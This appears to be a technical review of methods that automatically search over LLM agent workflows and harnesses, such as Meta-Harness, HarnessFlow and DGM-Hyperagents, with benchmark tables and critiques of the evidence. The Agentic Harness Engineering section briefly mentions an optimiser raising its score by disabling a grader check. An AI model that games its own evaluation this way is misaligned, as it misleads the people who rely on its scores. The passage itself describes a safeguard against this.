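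MaAS can accept a new block without retraining because the controller takes a description of each block as input. Zhang, Niu and colleagues left debate out of the library during training and added it for testing, and the controller chose it at what they considered a reasonable rate. They did not measure whether debate improved the answers.

The MaAS controller receives a record of which blocks ran in earlier layers but not their outputs, so it can't stop when two answers agree or add a check when they conflict. *EvoMAS* (2026) describes a system that chooses new workflows as the task proceeds. To calculate how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to cover the closest distance between the Earth and the Moon, it used one workflow to find his pace, another to find the distance and a third to do the calculation. It still selects from a fixed pool of agents, so it can change workflows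 during a run without writing code.

### Is a separate workflow for each query worth it?

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?*, repeated the comparison between AFlow and ScoreFlow with Qwen-Plus, a stronger executor. The first two columns of scores below come from the ScoreFlow paper and the last two from the repetition.

| Benchmark | AFlow, GPT-4o-mini | ScoreFlow, GPT-4o-mini | AFlow, Qwen-Plus | ScoreFlow, Qwen-Plus |
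|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 77.9 | 86.0 | 77.6 | 76.9 |
| DROP | 83.5 | 86.2 | 90.3 | 91.5 |
| HumanEval | 92.9 | 95.9 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| MBPP | 82.9 | 84.7 | 89.7 | 89.6 |
| GSM8K | 90.8 | 94.6 | 96.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH | 55.8 | 64.4 | 82.9 | 84.4 |
| Average | 80.6 | 85.3 | 89.4 | 89.8 |

ScoreFlow's lead shrank from 4.7 points to 0.4, and AFlow did slightly better on three of the six benchmarks. A stronger executor answers more questions correctly without help, so any workflow has less room to improve the score. Different grading may explain the change on HotPotQA, where the ScoreFlow paper used a model as judge and the repetition used AFlow's word-overlap score.

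Wang, Xu and colleagues also argue that a few fixed workflows can cover what a per-query method solves. On MATH, at least one of AFlow's five best workflows solved 87.0% of the questions, compared with ScoreFlow's 84.4%. But reaching 87.0% would require always choosing a correct answer when one of the five workflows produces it. Individually, the workflows averaged only 79.8%, so the pool would need a good way to choose between answers to match ScoreFlow. Even with perfect selection, running AFlow's best workflow five times would solve only 83.4%. The direct comparison is the better argument for a fixed workflow.

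MaAS's advantage in accuracy was also small in an outside test. In the HierFlow experiments, Li, Liu and colleagues measured an average of 77.4% for MaAS and 77.0% for AFlow. Its low running cost is therefore a stronger reason to use MaAS than its accuracy.

### Do these systems generalise?

Zhang, Niu and colleagues report that MaAS's controller works well on datasets it wasn't trained on. After training on MATH, MaAS scored 92.8% on GSM8K, slightly more than the 92.3% it scored after training on GSM8K itself. After training on HumanEval, it scored 50.3% on MATH, 1.5 points less than after training on MATH. AFlow's workflow for HumanEval scored 47.2% on MATH.

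Li, Liu and colleagues found larger losses. MaAS lost 1.7 points when it moved from MATH to GSM8K, and 2.6 when it moved from HumanEval to either MBPP or HotPotQA. AFlow lost 1.8, 2.4 and 3.5 points in the same tests. Even though its controller reads each query, MaAS did worse than a single call after the change of domain from HumanEval to HotPotQA, scoring 66.4% against 67.3%.

HierFlow needs no training, so it avoids this problem, but its search costs 2.0 cents per question on MATH, compared with less than 0.1 cents for a trained MaAS. The savings from using MaAS cover its training cost after about 180 questions.

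The widest test of transfer concerns systems that fit one design to each dataset. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (So, Jang and Kim, 2026) calls these systems adaptive, although they don't adapt to individual queries. The paper fits AFlow and AgentDropout, which removes agents and connections from a dense graph, to each of six datasets and tests each resulting design on all six. With GPT-oss-20B as the executor, AFlow's workflows averaged 52.9% on the datasets they were fitted to and 49.1% on the others.

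Some transfers failed almost completely. AgentDropout's system for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, scored 0.6% on multiple-choice legal questions because its agents kept answering "true" or "false". Sometimes fitting a system to a dataset didn't help even on that dataset. AFlow's workflow for SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored 33.0% there, the lowest of the six workflows. Overfitting to a domain can't explain that result, so the search itself must have selected a poor workflow.

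So and colleagues also tested the agents' roles and connections separately in AgentDropout. Replacing a dataset's connections with those learned on other datasets lowered performance by 1.2 points on average, while replacing its roles lowered it by 13.0. The largest drop from replacing connections was 5.4 points, on MuSiQue, where answers combine facts from several documents. A learned graph may therefore contain little that is specific to a task beyond the prompts at its nodes.

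The agents could be accurate on a new domain without working together as designed. In one run, an agent whose role was to extract legal text tried to solve a physics problem. For high accuracy with poor cooperation, So and colleagues use the term "illusory coordination". One of their measures is low when an agent's output has little in common with its role or closely resembles the other agents' outputs. An agent that sensibly ignores an irrelevant role would also get a low value, so a low value doesn't by itself show a failure.

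Training on a mixture of all six datasets looked like a remedy with GPT-oss-20B, because AFlow then averaged 55.6%, more than the workflows fitted to each dataset. But with Qwen3-30B, mixed training lowered AFlow's average from 51.9% to 46.1% and AgentDropout's from 49.3% to 22.0%. Given the Qwen3-30B results, So and colleagues seem too optimistic in describing mixed training as promising.

Reusing lessons from earlier searches may work better than reusing a finished workflow. In *Why Search When You Can Transfer?*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) extract rules for combining steps from past searches, then give a language model those rules and some example workflows so that it can write a workflow for a new task in one pass. Replacing every operator name in the examples with a random string preserved more than 93% of the average performance, so the model must have learned mainly from how the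 steps were arranged. This is consistent with the finding about roles, because the model writes new prompts for each task.

Team size can also change. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of models that learn to delegate work, notes that Kimi K2.5 was trained with up to 100 sub-agents, while its successor, K2.6, has reportedly been deployed with up to 300. Few researchers have tested whether a policy learned at one team size still works at another. Such a policy can also stop delegating during training if the extra reward for launching sub-agents is phased out too abruptly.

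## Meta-Harness and HarnessFlow: searching the whole program around a model

A workflow is only part of the harness. AFlow can change the prompts and the code that connects them, but people write the loop that runs the agent, the interfaces to its tools and the code that tracks its state. These parts matter little when a task takes a few calls, but when it takes a hundred, success also depends on which earlier messages the executor still sees, what happens after a command fails, and whether anything checks the result before the agent stops. By 2026, researchers had begun to search over the complete harness, including its prompts, tools, memory, context handling, checks and error recovery.

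*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an office agent that processes budget requests. A meta-agent adapted the harness for Gemma 4, a small open model, by writing a fixed plan, removing tools the task didn't need, and adding a script that stops the model from sending the same message twice. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 98.3%. The much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 97.3% in the original harness, and Gemma 4 in the adapted harness cost 8% as much. A prompt optimiser could have written the plan but not the script, because it changes only the prompt.

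### How Meta-Harness searches

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) hands most of the search to a coding agent, a language model that can run commands, read files and edit code. The agent was Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. The search keeps a folder for every harness it has tried, containing the source code, scores and execution traces. Each iteration has four steps.

1. The coding agent looks through the folders with ordinary search commands and tries to work out why earlier harnesses failed.
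2. It writes one or more new harnesses, each a single Python file.
3. A quick test rejects any program that lacks the required interface.
4. Separate evaluation code runs the remaining programs on the search tasks and saves the results in new folders.

A typical run evaluates about 60 harnesses over 20 iterations. The agent is free to choose which harness to start from and whether to make a small edit or a complete rewrite.

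ADAS also keeps an archive, but it puts every program and score into the meta-agent's prompt. Execution traces are far too long for that. One evaluation in the Meta-Harness experiments could produce 10 million tokens of logs, while the earlier text optimisers that Lee and colleagues surveyed used 100 to 30,000 tokens per step. In a run on command-line tasks, the coding agent read a median of 82 files per iteration, about 41% of them source code and 40% traces.

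Access to the raw traces seems to help. In a text classification experiment, the best harness scored 41.3% when the coding agent could read only code and scores, and 38.7% when it also had summaries written by a model. With the raw traces, the best harness scored 56.7% and even the median one scored 50.0%. Nie and colleagues had found that longer traces helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The results may differ because a coding agent can choose which parts of the traces to read.

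### Results on three kinds of task

Lee and colleagues compared the harnesses they found with ones that people had designed. The figures are percentages of correct answers or completed tasks.

| Task | Executor | Best hand-designed harness | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification, three datasets | GPT-OSS-120B | 40.9 | 48.6 |
| 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems | Average of five models | 38.1 | 38.8 |
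| Terminal-Bench 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8 | 76.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.5 | 37.6 |

In the classification task, the executor receives labelled examples one at a time and uses them to label new cases. The winning harness lists all the possible labels, shows the most relevant stored example of each, and then shows pairs of similar examples with different labels. It beat ACE, a hand-designed memory system, by 16 points on criminal charges and 9 on medical diagnoses, but lost by 2 on chemical reactions. On nine datasets not used in the search, it averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE.

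Lee and colleagues also gave other search methods the same coding model and the same number of evaluations. On the search tasks, the best harness from TTT-Discover scored 45.6% and the best from OpenEvolve 43.3%, about the same as the best of a set of independent samples (44.2%). *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) warns that researchers often compare such systems on too few runs to tell a better method from luck, but Meta-Harness's 11-point lead is large.

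For mathematics, the search produced a harness that retrieves worked examples from more than 500,000 solved problems. The harness uses keywords to sort each new problem into combinatorics, geometry, number theory or a default group, and applies a different retrieval rule to each group. It raised average accuracy across five models by 4.7 points over no retrieval, but by only 0.7 points over a standard method that retrieves the five most similar problems. Lee and colleagues call all five models held out, although they used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to select the harness.

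Lee and colleagues used all 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 for both the search and the final score. They argue that a split would have left too few tasks to guide the search, and they checked the code for text copied from particular tasks. Even so, the scores are evidence only about those 89 tasks. With Opus 4.6, Meta-Harness scored 1.7 points more than Terminus-KIRA, the hand-designed harness it built on. The main change to Terminus-KIRA was about 80 lines of code that list the machine's files, programming languages and package managers before the first model call, which saves the executor two to four exploratory steps. ForgeCode scored higher than Meta-Harness, though Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce its result from the public code.

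The search log from this experiment shows how the coding agent reached that change. Its first two harnesses each fixed a suspected bug and told the executor to clean up after itself. They scored 58.9% and 57.8%, down from 64.4%. The agent concluded that the cleanup instruction had lowered the scores by making the executor delete files it still needed. A version with the bug fixes but without that instruction scored 63.3%. After three more failures, the agent stopped changing the control loop and added the list of files and tools instead.

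Lee and colleagues present this as causal reasoning, and it does look like good engineering practice. But every score in the log is a multiple of 1/90, which suggests 90 trials and a standard error of about 5 points. The two failures that started this line of reasoning amount to five and six fewer successful trials. The scores alone are therefore weak evidence for the diagnosis, though the traces may have supported it.

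### The argument against fixed search rules

A rule such as "make a small edit to one of the best candidates" works well when small edits have small effects, but Lee and colleagues argue that small edits to code often have large effects. A change to what the memory stores may alter an answer many steps later, and it's impossible to tell from the final score which line was responsible. A coding agent can follow the trace back to the step where the run went wrong and decide how much to rewrite. In the mathematics search, the agent combined a good geometry rule from one series of harnesses with a good combinatorics rule from another, though nobody had programmed a step for combining candidates.

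They also expect a search with few fixed rules to improve automatically as coding agents improve. They think the approach became practical only in early 2026, after coding agents improved markedly. Their prediction is plausible, but they tested only one coding agent.

### HarnessFlow: a search tree and a library

Hong and colleagues' system, introduced in *HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), keeps the coding agent but brings back a rule for choosing what to edit. Like AFlow, it arranges its candidates in a tree of edits, but each candidate is a complete harness. For each attempt, it takes the five highest-scoring harnesses and picks harness i as the parent with probability

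$$\pi(i) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{q_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/\tau}} + \varepsilon\,\frac{(1+d_i)^{-1}}{\sum_j (1+d_j)^{-1}}$$

Here q is a harness's validation score, d is the number of harnesses already made directly from it, and τ is roughly the standard error of the scores. The constant ε, set to 0.35, gives some weight to harnesses the search has developed least. Suppose only two harnesses are available, with scores of 0.78 and 0.74, and τ is 0.02. Based on score alone, the better one would have an 88% chance of being chosen. If three harnesses have already been made directly from it and none from the other, its chance falls to 64%.

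The coding agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, edits the chosen parent but can read the code and traces of every earlier harness. It also has a library of 21 Python modules for jobs such as shortening observations, keeping notes and checking the arguments of tool calls. The agent may copy or adapt these modules or write something new, so the library doesn't limit the design space.

Hong and colleagues allowed 15 attempts per benchmark, with GPT-5.4-mini as the executor. They ran Meta-Harness with the same coding agent, starting harness and number of attempts. The table gives test scores in percent.

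| Benchmark | Starting harness | Codex | Meta-Harness | HarnessFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 64.0 | 75.9 | 74.6 | 81.8 |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 72.0 | 73.2 | 76.8 | 80.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.8 | 66.2 | 66.3 | 69.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 72.4 | 74.7 | 76.6 | 76.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.1 | 68.7 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
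| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 28.3 | 30.2 | 30.1 | 32.5 |
| Average | 58.6 | 64.8 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

HarnessFlow averages 69.48%, 3.95 points above Meta-Harness. Most of that lead comes from τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified. The comparison used fifteen attempts, a quarter of a typical Meta-Harness run, so it provides little evidence about larger budgets. When Hong and colleagues repeated the search on three benchmarks with the stronger GPT-5.4 as the executor, the lead shrank to 1.9 points, from 4.8 on the same benchmarks with GPT-5.4-mini.

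### What the tree and the library contribute

Hong and colleagues repeated the search without the library on three benchmarks. The average fell from 65.0% to 63.4%, mostly because the τ²-bench score dropped 4 points. Meta-Harness averaged 60.5% on the same three benchmarks, so the library accounts for about 1.6 points of the 4.5-point lead. The tree seems to account for the other 2.9.

Another experiment makes this less clear. Hong and colleagues kept the tree and the library but chose parents from the shortlist either by score alone (ε = 0) or by number of children alone (ε = 1).

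| Benchmark | Meta-Harness | Score alone | Children alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 74.6 | 74.2 | 72.8 | 81.8 |
| AppWorld | 76.8 | 78.8 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 |
| Average | 73.4 | 73.9 | 73.7 | 79.3 |

With either rule alone, HarnessFlow did hardly better than Meta-Harness, despite having both a tree and a library. Hong and colleagues conclude that the two signals complement each other. That may be right, but a reliable gain of more than 5 points would be surprising from a moderate change in how 15 parents are chosen. As in the Grammar Search experiments, the published standard deviations don't include variation between searches. If each setting had only one search, a lucky run with the default setting could produce the same pattern. Running several searches per setting, including some with the library but no rule for choosing parents,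 would distinguish these explanations.

### DGM-Hyperagents: editing the program that proposes changes

HarnessFlow and Meta-Harness improve a harness but leave the coding agent unchanged. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) goes further by editing its own code, but it decides what to improve using a fixed procedure that people wrote for programming tasks. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. Its system, DGM-Hyperagents, puts the program that solves tasks and the program that proposes changes in one Python codebase, and the proposer can rewrite any of it, including itself. The underlying model and the evaluation stay fixed. In the main experiments, so does the rule for choosing parents, which favours agents with high scores and few working children.

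The researchers tested the system on predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and on writing reward functions for training a simulated robot. The table gives median test scores from five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| DGM, adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| DGM-Hyperagents with a fixed proposer | 0.000 | 0.213 |
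| DGM-Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| DGM-Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The gain over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant, but matching its score without manual work is useful. The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the rise to 0.710 came from fixing that. The version with a fixed proposer, which imitates ADAS, probably failed for the same reason in most runs. A stronger coding agent might have noticed the fault at once, so the experiment may overstate how much a good proposer gains from editing itself.

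A transfer experiment gives better evidence that the proposer improved. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues froze proposers that had evolved on these two tasks and had them design graders for olympiad mathematics. The original proposer made no progress in the median run of 50 iterations, while the evolved ones made substantial progress. The evolved proposers' additions included a persistent memory and records of past performance, which Meta-Harness gives its coding agent from the start.

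*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) tested a similar idea with one frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model plays text games, rewrites its harness and revises its strategy for rewriting the harness, while a fixed outer layer runs the process. Progress rose by 39 percentage points on BabyAI, a set of simple navigation tasks, but did not rise on NetHack, a much harder game. Zhou concludes that a search needs informative scores and that no harness can make up for abilities the model lacks.

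### Agentic Harness Engineering: edits to named components

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restricts what the proposer can edit. It divides the harness into seven kinds of component, each in its own files: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware (code that manages context and errors between model calls), skills (written procedures), settings for sub-agents, and long-term memory. The proposer can't change the grader, the logs or the executor's settings, so it can't raise its score by disabling a check or increasing the executor's reasoning.

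With each edit, the proposer has to record the failure it saw, the suspected cause, and which tasks it predicts the edit will fix or might break. The system compares these predictions with the next round's results and reverts edits that didn't work. Ten iterations with GPT-5.4, starting from a harness with only a command-line tool, raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. Codex scored 71.9%. The search and the final score again used the same 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the finished harness solved 75.6% of tasks, compared with 75.2% for the starting one, and used 12% fewer tokens.

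Because the components are separate, Lin, Liu and colleagues could add the evolved version of each one to the starting harness by itself. Memory raised the score by 5.6 points, tools by 3.3 and middleware by 2.2, while the new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3. As with AgentSquare's modules, the effects weren't independent even though the code was separate. The researchers say several components made the executor recheck its work, and together they used up steps that long tasks needed.

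The recorded predictions show how well a model can predict the effects of its own edits. About 34% of the fixes it predicted occurred, five times the rate for random guesses. It was much worse at predicting which tasks an edit would break, and identified only 11% of them, about twice the rate for guessing.

### Do stronger proposers need fewer restrictions?

A restricted design space raises p, the chance that an attempt is good, by excluding broken or pointless code. A model that can read traces, test its edits and fix its own mistakes may have a high p without the restriction, in which case a narrow space mostly rules out useful changes. This supports Lee and colleagues' case for editing the whole program, though the search itself may still need structure.

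Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined that second question in *Causal Improvement Graph for Agentic Harness Optimization*. Their method, CIG, keeps linked notes on each observation, its proposed explanation, the change made and the result. The graph describes the search history, not the workflow, and the proposer can still write any harness. They compared CIG with a free search that had the full history and the same eight evaluations. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3.5-Plus as the executor.

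| Proposer | Free search | CIG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0 | 64.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.2 | 65.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6 | 65.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.0 | 63.0 |

The free search gave almost the same result with every proposer. Moving from GPT-5.5 to the newer GPT-5.6 Sol added 0.4 points to the free search and 3.0 points with CIG, so the gap grew, when it should have narrowed if better models made structure unnecessary. However, all five proposers were strong 2026 models, and the free search was the researchers' own implementation rather than Meta-Harness itself. In another test, shuffling the links between the notes lowered scores by 1.4 to 1.8 points, so the benefit didn't come just from writing more down.

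The choice of proposer mattered little in a broader comparison, *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Seven models updated harnesses for the same executors, and their average gains differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. But the models could edit only skills, prompts and memories. Writing advice is much easier than changing a control loop without breaking it, so a weak proposer may do worse when it has to edit the whole program.

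Average gains can also hide differences in reliability. On customer-service tasks, *Beyond Prompts* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the largest average gain as the proposer, but GPT-5.5 produced the best results among the weaker runs. It recommends cheaper proposers for exploration and stronger ones when the chosen harness has to be reliably better.

### Costlier evaluations and more room to overfit

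Reliability matters more as each evaluation becomes more expensive. Hong and colleagues ran every candidate five times on about 100 validation tasks. If a candidate costs as much to run as their finished harnesses, one such evaluation would cost about $11 on WebShop and $474 on BrowseComp-Plus. Evaluating the starting harness and 15 candidates would cost about $180 on WebShop and $7,600 on BrowseComp-Plus, excluding the cost of the coding agent. For a 95% chance of at least one good harness in only 15 independent attempts, p has to be about 18%.

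A whole harness also has more places to store lessons that apply only to the validation tasks. The harnesses Lee and colleagues discovered are 100 to 1,000 lines long, and the coding agent writes them after reading detailed records of those tasks. HarnessFlow's gains were smaller on new tasks, though most of the improvement carried over. Its score rose by 11.6 points on the validation set and 8.3 on the test set for SWE-bench Verified, and by 22.0 and 17.9 for τ²-bench. Some of this drop is expected because the search keeps the highest of 16 noisy scores, and the two sets may also differ in difficulty.

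Lee and colleagues argue that overfitting is easier to spot in code than in a model's weights, because a reader can see a hard-coded answer. A rule that happens to suit the validation tasks is harder to recognise. *Self-Harness* (2026) guards against such rules by making small edits and rejecting any that improve performance on one group of tasks but reduce it on another. Performance improved for all nine combinations of model and benchmark, both on the tasks used to propose edits and on a held-out group. However, *Self-Harness* appears to use the held-out group to decide which edits to keep, so an unbiased score would require a third group of tasks.

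## Experiments that compare the representations directly

Most comparisons so far are between complete systems, so the search method often changed along with the representation. Measuring what a representation contributes requires changing only the representation.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Let Ŵ be the workflow that a search returns when it uses representation R and budget B. The quantity to compare is its expected test score, averaged over repeated searches:

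$$Q(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_{\text{test}}(\hat{W}_{R,B})\right]$$

The difference Q(R₂) − Q(R₁) is the effect of the representation only if both searches use the same meta-agent, executor, blocks, feedback, starting workflow and budget. The budget should include the meta-agent's own tokens, because a search that uses more tokens to analyse failures may score higher for that reason. The tasks also have to be ones on which a workflow can improve performance.

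Even then, the difference can come from the notation or from the design space. Rewriting the same set of workflows in a new notation changes only the probability p that a proposal is good, while moving to a larger design space also changes which workflows can be expressed. An experiment on notation therefore can't show whether the extra freedom of unrestricted Python is worthwhile.

*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) mainly compares an agent's open-ended loop with an explicit graph that also replaces calls to a large model with cheaper computation. To separate these two changes, a follow-up experiment on 30 held-out tasks kept the graph and changed only the model that makes the decisions. With a large general model instead of a specialised one, each run cost about seven times as much and the success rate stayed the same. Replacing the loop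 with the compiled workflow cut the cost about a hundredfold, so most of the saving came from the graph. Each version ran only once per task, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference in success rate.

### FLOWRIGHT: four ways to write one graph

*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows*, by Guo, Wang and colleagues, contains the closest thing to a fair test of notation. Their system, FLOWRIGHT, trains small models to write workflows. A generator model reads a task and arranges agents from a shared pool, other models run the workflow, and a program scores the answer. In the comparison of notations, every role used Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model.

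The generator wrote its workflows in one of four forms, which differ in where they record the control flow:

- A schema lists the steps and their dependencies, with the control flow in a separate block.
- A graph gives each edge a type, such as "sequence".
- A state machine attaches conditions and repeat limits to its transitions.
- Code consists of blocks whose types carry the control flow.

All four representations are JSON, including the code, which is a kind of pseudocode and never runs as Python. Before execution, a converter turns each of them into the same kind of directed graph, with sequential, parallel, conditional and limited-loop edges. The four therefore have almost the same design space, and the experiment measures how well a small model writes in each.

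Guo and colleagues ran their tests on harder versions of existing datasets because they had found little need for a workflow on the ordinary ones. Most of the harder versions bundle three or five questions into one task. On 200 questions about long documents, an untrained workflow scored 40.5% and a single agent with the same compute budget scored 48.0%. On a bundled version of that dataset, the workflow scored 51.6% and the single agent 12.3%. The main tests cover 12 datasets in 44 combinations of dataset, bundling method and difficulty.

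The table gives accuracy in percent before and after reinforcement learning, which trained only the generator.

| Form | Untrained | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 34.12 | 35.86 | 1.74 |
| Schema | 32.09 | 34.92 | 2.83 |
| State machine | 30.21 | 32.83 | 2.62 |
| Graph | 31.6 to 34.1 | 32.8 to 35.4 | 1.25 |

The code scores and all four gains are reported figures. The state machine's scores are calculated from the reported gap between the best and worst forms, which shrank from 3.91 points to 3.03. The schema's scores are based on the assumption that the main experiments, which report the same gain of 2.83, used the schema. These figures give only a range for the graph's scores.

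Code led both before and after training. Before training, it beat the schema by 2.03 points, nearly three-quarters of what reinforcement learning added to the schema's score. This is a useful gain because changing the notation requires no training. The 44 test sets contain about 54,000 questions, counting repeats across sets, so the choice of questions probably explains little of this gap. After training, code's lead over the schema was only 0.94 points. Another training run might have reversed that order, and the paper reports no spread across repeated runs for the four forms.

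Training narrowed the overall gap, but it didn't simply help the weaker forms catch up. The graph started below code and still gained least.

### Rewarding validity and bundling the parts

FLOWRIGHT's reward gives some credit to workflows that are well formed but don't produce the right answer. For the generator, it is

$$h = 0.1f + 0.1v + 0.8a + 0.1c$$

where f is 1 if the output can be parsed, v measures whether it is a valid graph over the available agents, and a is the accuracy of the final answer. The last term, c, is minus the fraction of the generator's nodes that caused a failure. If one of five nodes fails and two later nodes fail as a result, only the first counts, so c is −0.2.

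The main experiments train with GRPO, as FlowReasoner did, so the model learns from differences in reward between workflows for the same task. Suppose a model writes eight workflows that all parse but give wrong answers, and four of them are valid. With rewards for format and accuracy alone, all eight score 0.1 and the model learns nothing. The validity term raises the four valid ones to 0.2, so the model can learn to favor them.

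The validity reward made the largest difference. Training with rewards for format and accuracy alone raised accuracy by 0.07 points. Adding the validity reward increased the gain to 2.14, and adding the penalty for failed nodes increased it to 2.83. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the corresponding gains were 0.80, 3.09 and 3.84. The validity reward presumably worked by raising the share of valid candidates. That can help a 4-billion-parameter model, but it can help much less when a meta-agent's workflows are already 97% valid.

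Guo and colleagues also compared two ways of presenting the pool. In a modular pool, the generator picks agents, tools and skills separately and combines them. In the other, each agent comes in a capsule with the tools and skills it needs. The modular pool allows more combinations, but with untrained models the capsules scored 3.83 points higher. Training raised the modular pool's score by 4.50 points and the capsules' by 2.83, which cut the capsules' lead to 2.16.

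This is direct evidence that a restriction can help a weak generator and that training reduces the restriction's advantage. Using a larger model didn't reduce it, since the capsules led by 3.87 points with the untrained Qwen3.5-9B, almost the same as with the 4-billion-parameter model.

The small model's accuracy was 4.83 points higher when it could create a missing agent, tool or skill during construction than when it had a fixed pool. This difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the four notations without training. However, the model did worse when it had to assemble every agent from separate pieces.

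### SEW: five text encodings

*SEW* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of writing a workflow that generates code: Python, pseudo-code, YAML (a format common in configuration files), BPMN (the business-process notation mentioned earlier) and CoRE. A CoRE workflow is a list of numbered steps in plain language, each with a type and the number of the next step.

For each encoding, Liu and colleagues gave a language model a template workflow and many different instructions to change it. They then measured how many of the new workflows were valid and how many produced executable Python. The experiments in their revised paper use Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3.

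| Encoding | Valid workflow | Executable output |
|---|---|---|
| BPMN | 91.5% | 58.0% |
| Python | 91.0% | 50.0% |
| YAML | 83.5% | 60.5% |
| CoRE | 78.5% | 80.5% |
| Pseudo-code | 60.0% | 45.0% |

Python was half a point behind BPMN on validity and fourth on executable output, where CoRE led by 20 points. The executable output measure counts a workflow as a success if it returns a program that runs, even if the program is wrong. The paper gives no task score for each encoding, so it doesn't show which one led to the most correct programs.

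All the rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which fits a sample of 200 workflows per encoding. At that size, CoRE's lead in executable output is much too large to be due to chance, while the 8-point gap between BPMN and Python is less certain.

CoRE's parsing rate is lower than its completion rate, by the equivalent of four workflows in 200. Liu and colleagues write that this cannot happen, because a workflow has to parse before it can finish. One possible explanation is that the language model that interprets CoRE carries out some workflows that a strict parser would reject. If so, some of CoRE's lead comes from the interpreter accepting invalid workflows rather than from the notation.

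The templates differ in content too. The YAML template names each agent's inputs and output, while the CoRE template names only the steps and their order, so the model has fewer details to get wrong in a CoRE workflow. In one of the failed Python workflows printed in the paper, an agent's input doesn't match the previous agent's output. Another ends with a code reviewer, so it returns a review instead of a program. The second mistake could occur in any of the five encodings.

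The published task scores can't replace a comparison of encodings, because they come from the best workflows found, after their prompts had also evolved. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, one workflow scored 55.0% before the agents' prompts evolved and 60.2% afterwards, a gain that had little to do with how the workflow was encoded. In the paper's example of an evolved prompt, the agent that summarises the programming task first receives a creative-writing exercise about a floating city above a dying Earth.

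A compiler can remove much of the difficulty of an encoding. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a model writes a short YAML description and ordinary code expands it into the JSON that the platform requires. The compiler also handles repetitive work, such as turning "all except these values" into a chain of conditions. Between 99% and 100% of the resulting files were valid JSON, and the remaining errors were missing steps or wrong values. A system can therefore still use workflows whose notation models write badly, if a compiler like this produces the notation.

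### ADIAS: from prompts to open code

FLOWRIGHT and SEW vary the notation, whereas *ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that can edit different amounts of an agent. SkillOpt edits only a document of advice, and Agentic Harness Engineering edits named components. Meta-Harness can rewrite the whole agent program, and DGM-Hyperagents can also rewrite the program that proposes changes. The fixed baseline is a handcrafted agent with a memory of the current task.

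Every automated method used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as both designer and executor, and had ten rounds of 15 training episodes each. The table gives test scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The τ-Bench tasks are customers' requests to return goods, and TextCraft is a crafting game based on Minecraft.

| Method | τ-Bench returns | ALFWorld | TextCraft | WebShop | ScienceWorld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
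| SkillOpt | 12.5 | 0.0 | 37.0 | 22.3 | 30.1 | 20.4 |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | 56.2 | 78.4 | 35.0 | 57.3 | 42.6 | 53.9 |
| Meta-Harness | 43.8 | 59.7 | 24.0 | 46.0 | 26.5 | 40.0 |
| DGM-Hyperagents | 59.4 | 69.4 | 76.0 | 57.5 | 50.9 | 62.6 |
| ADIAS | 81.3 | 94.0 | 91.0 | 69.4 | 56.3 | 78.4 |
| Handcrafted agent | 75.0 | 70.9 | 38.0 | 39.1 | 38.1 | 52.2 |
| *Number of test tasks* | *32* | *134* | *100* | *50* | *102* | |

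ADIAS allows any part of the program to change but limits each revision to at most three components, such as the prompt, the memory and the planner. A search can still reach a very different program over many rounds. If the score falls after a revision, there are few changed components to check.

ADIAS keeps a record of problems in addition to the usual archive of programs. After each round, a diagnostic agent looks for recurring failures in the execution traces. The record stores the evidence for each problem, its current status and the result of every attempted repair. The optimiser chooses a few problems to work on, then picks the earlier program that is the best starting point for fixing them, which may not be the one with the highest score.

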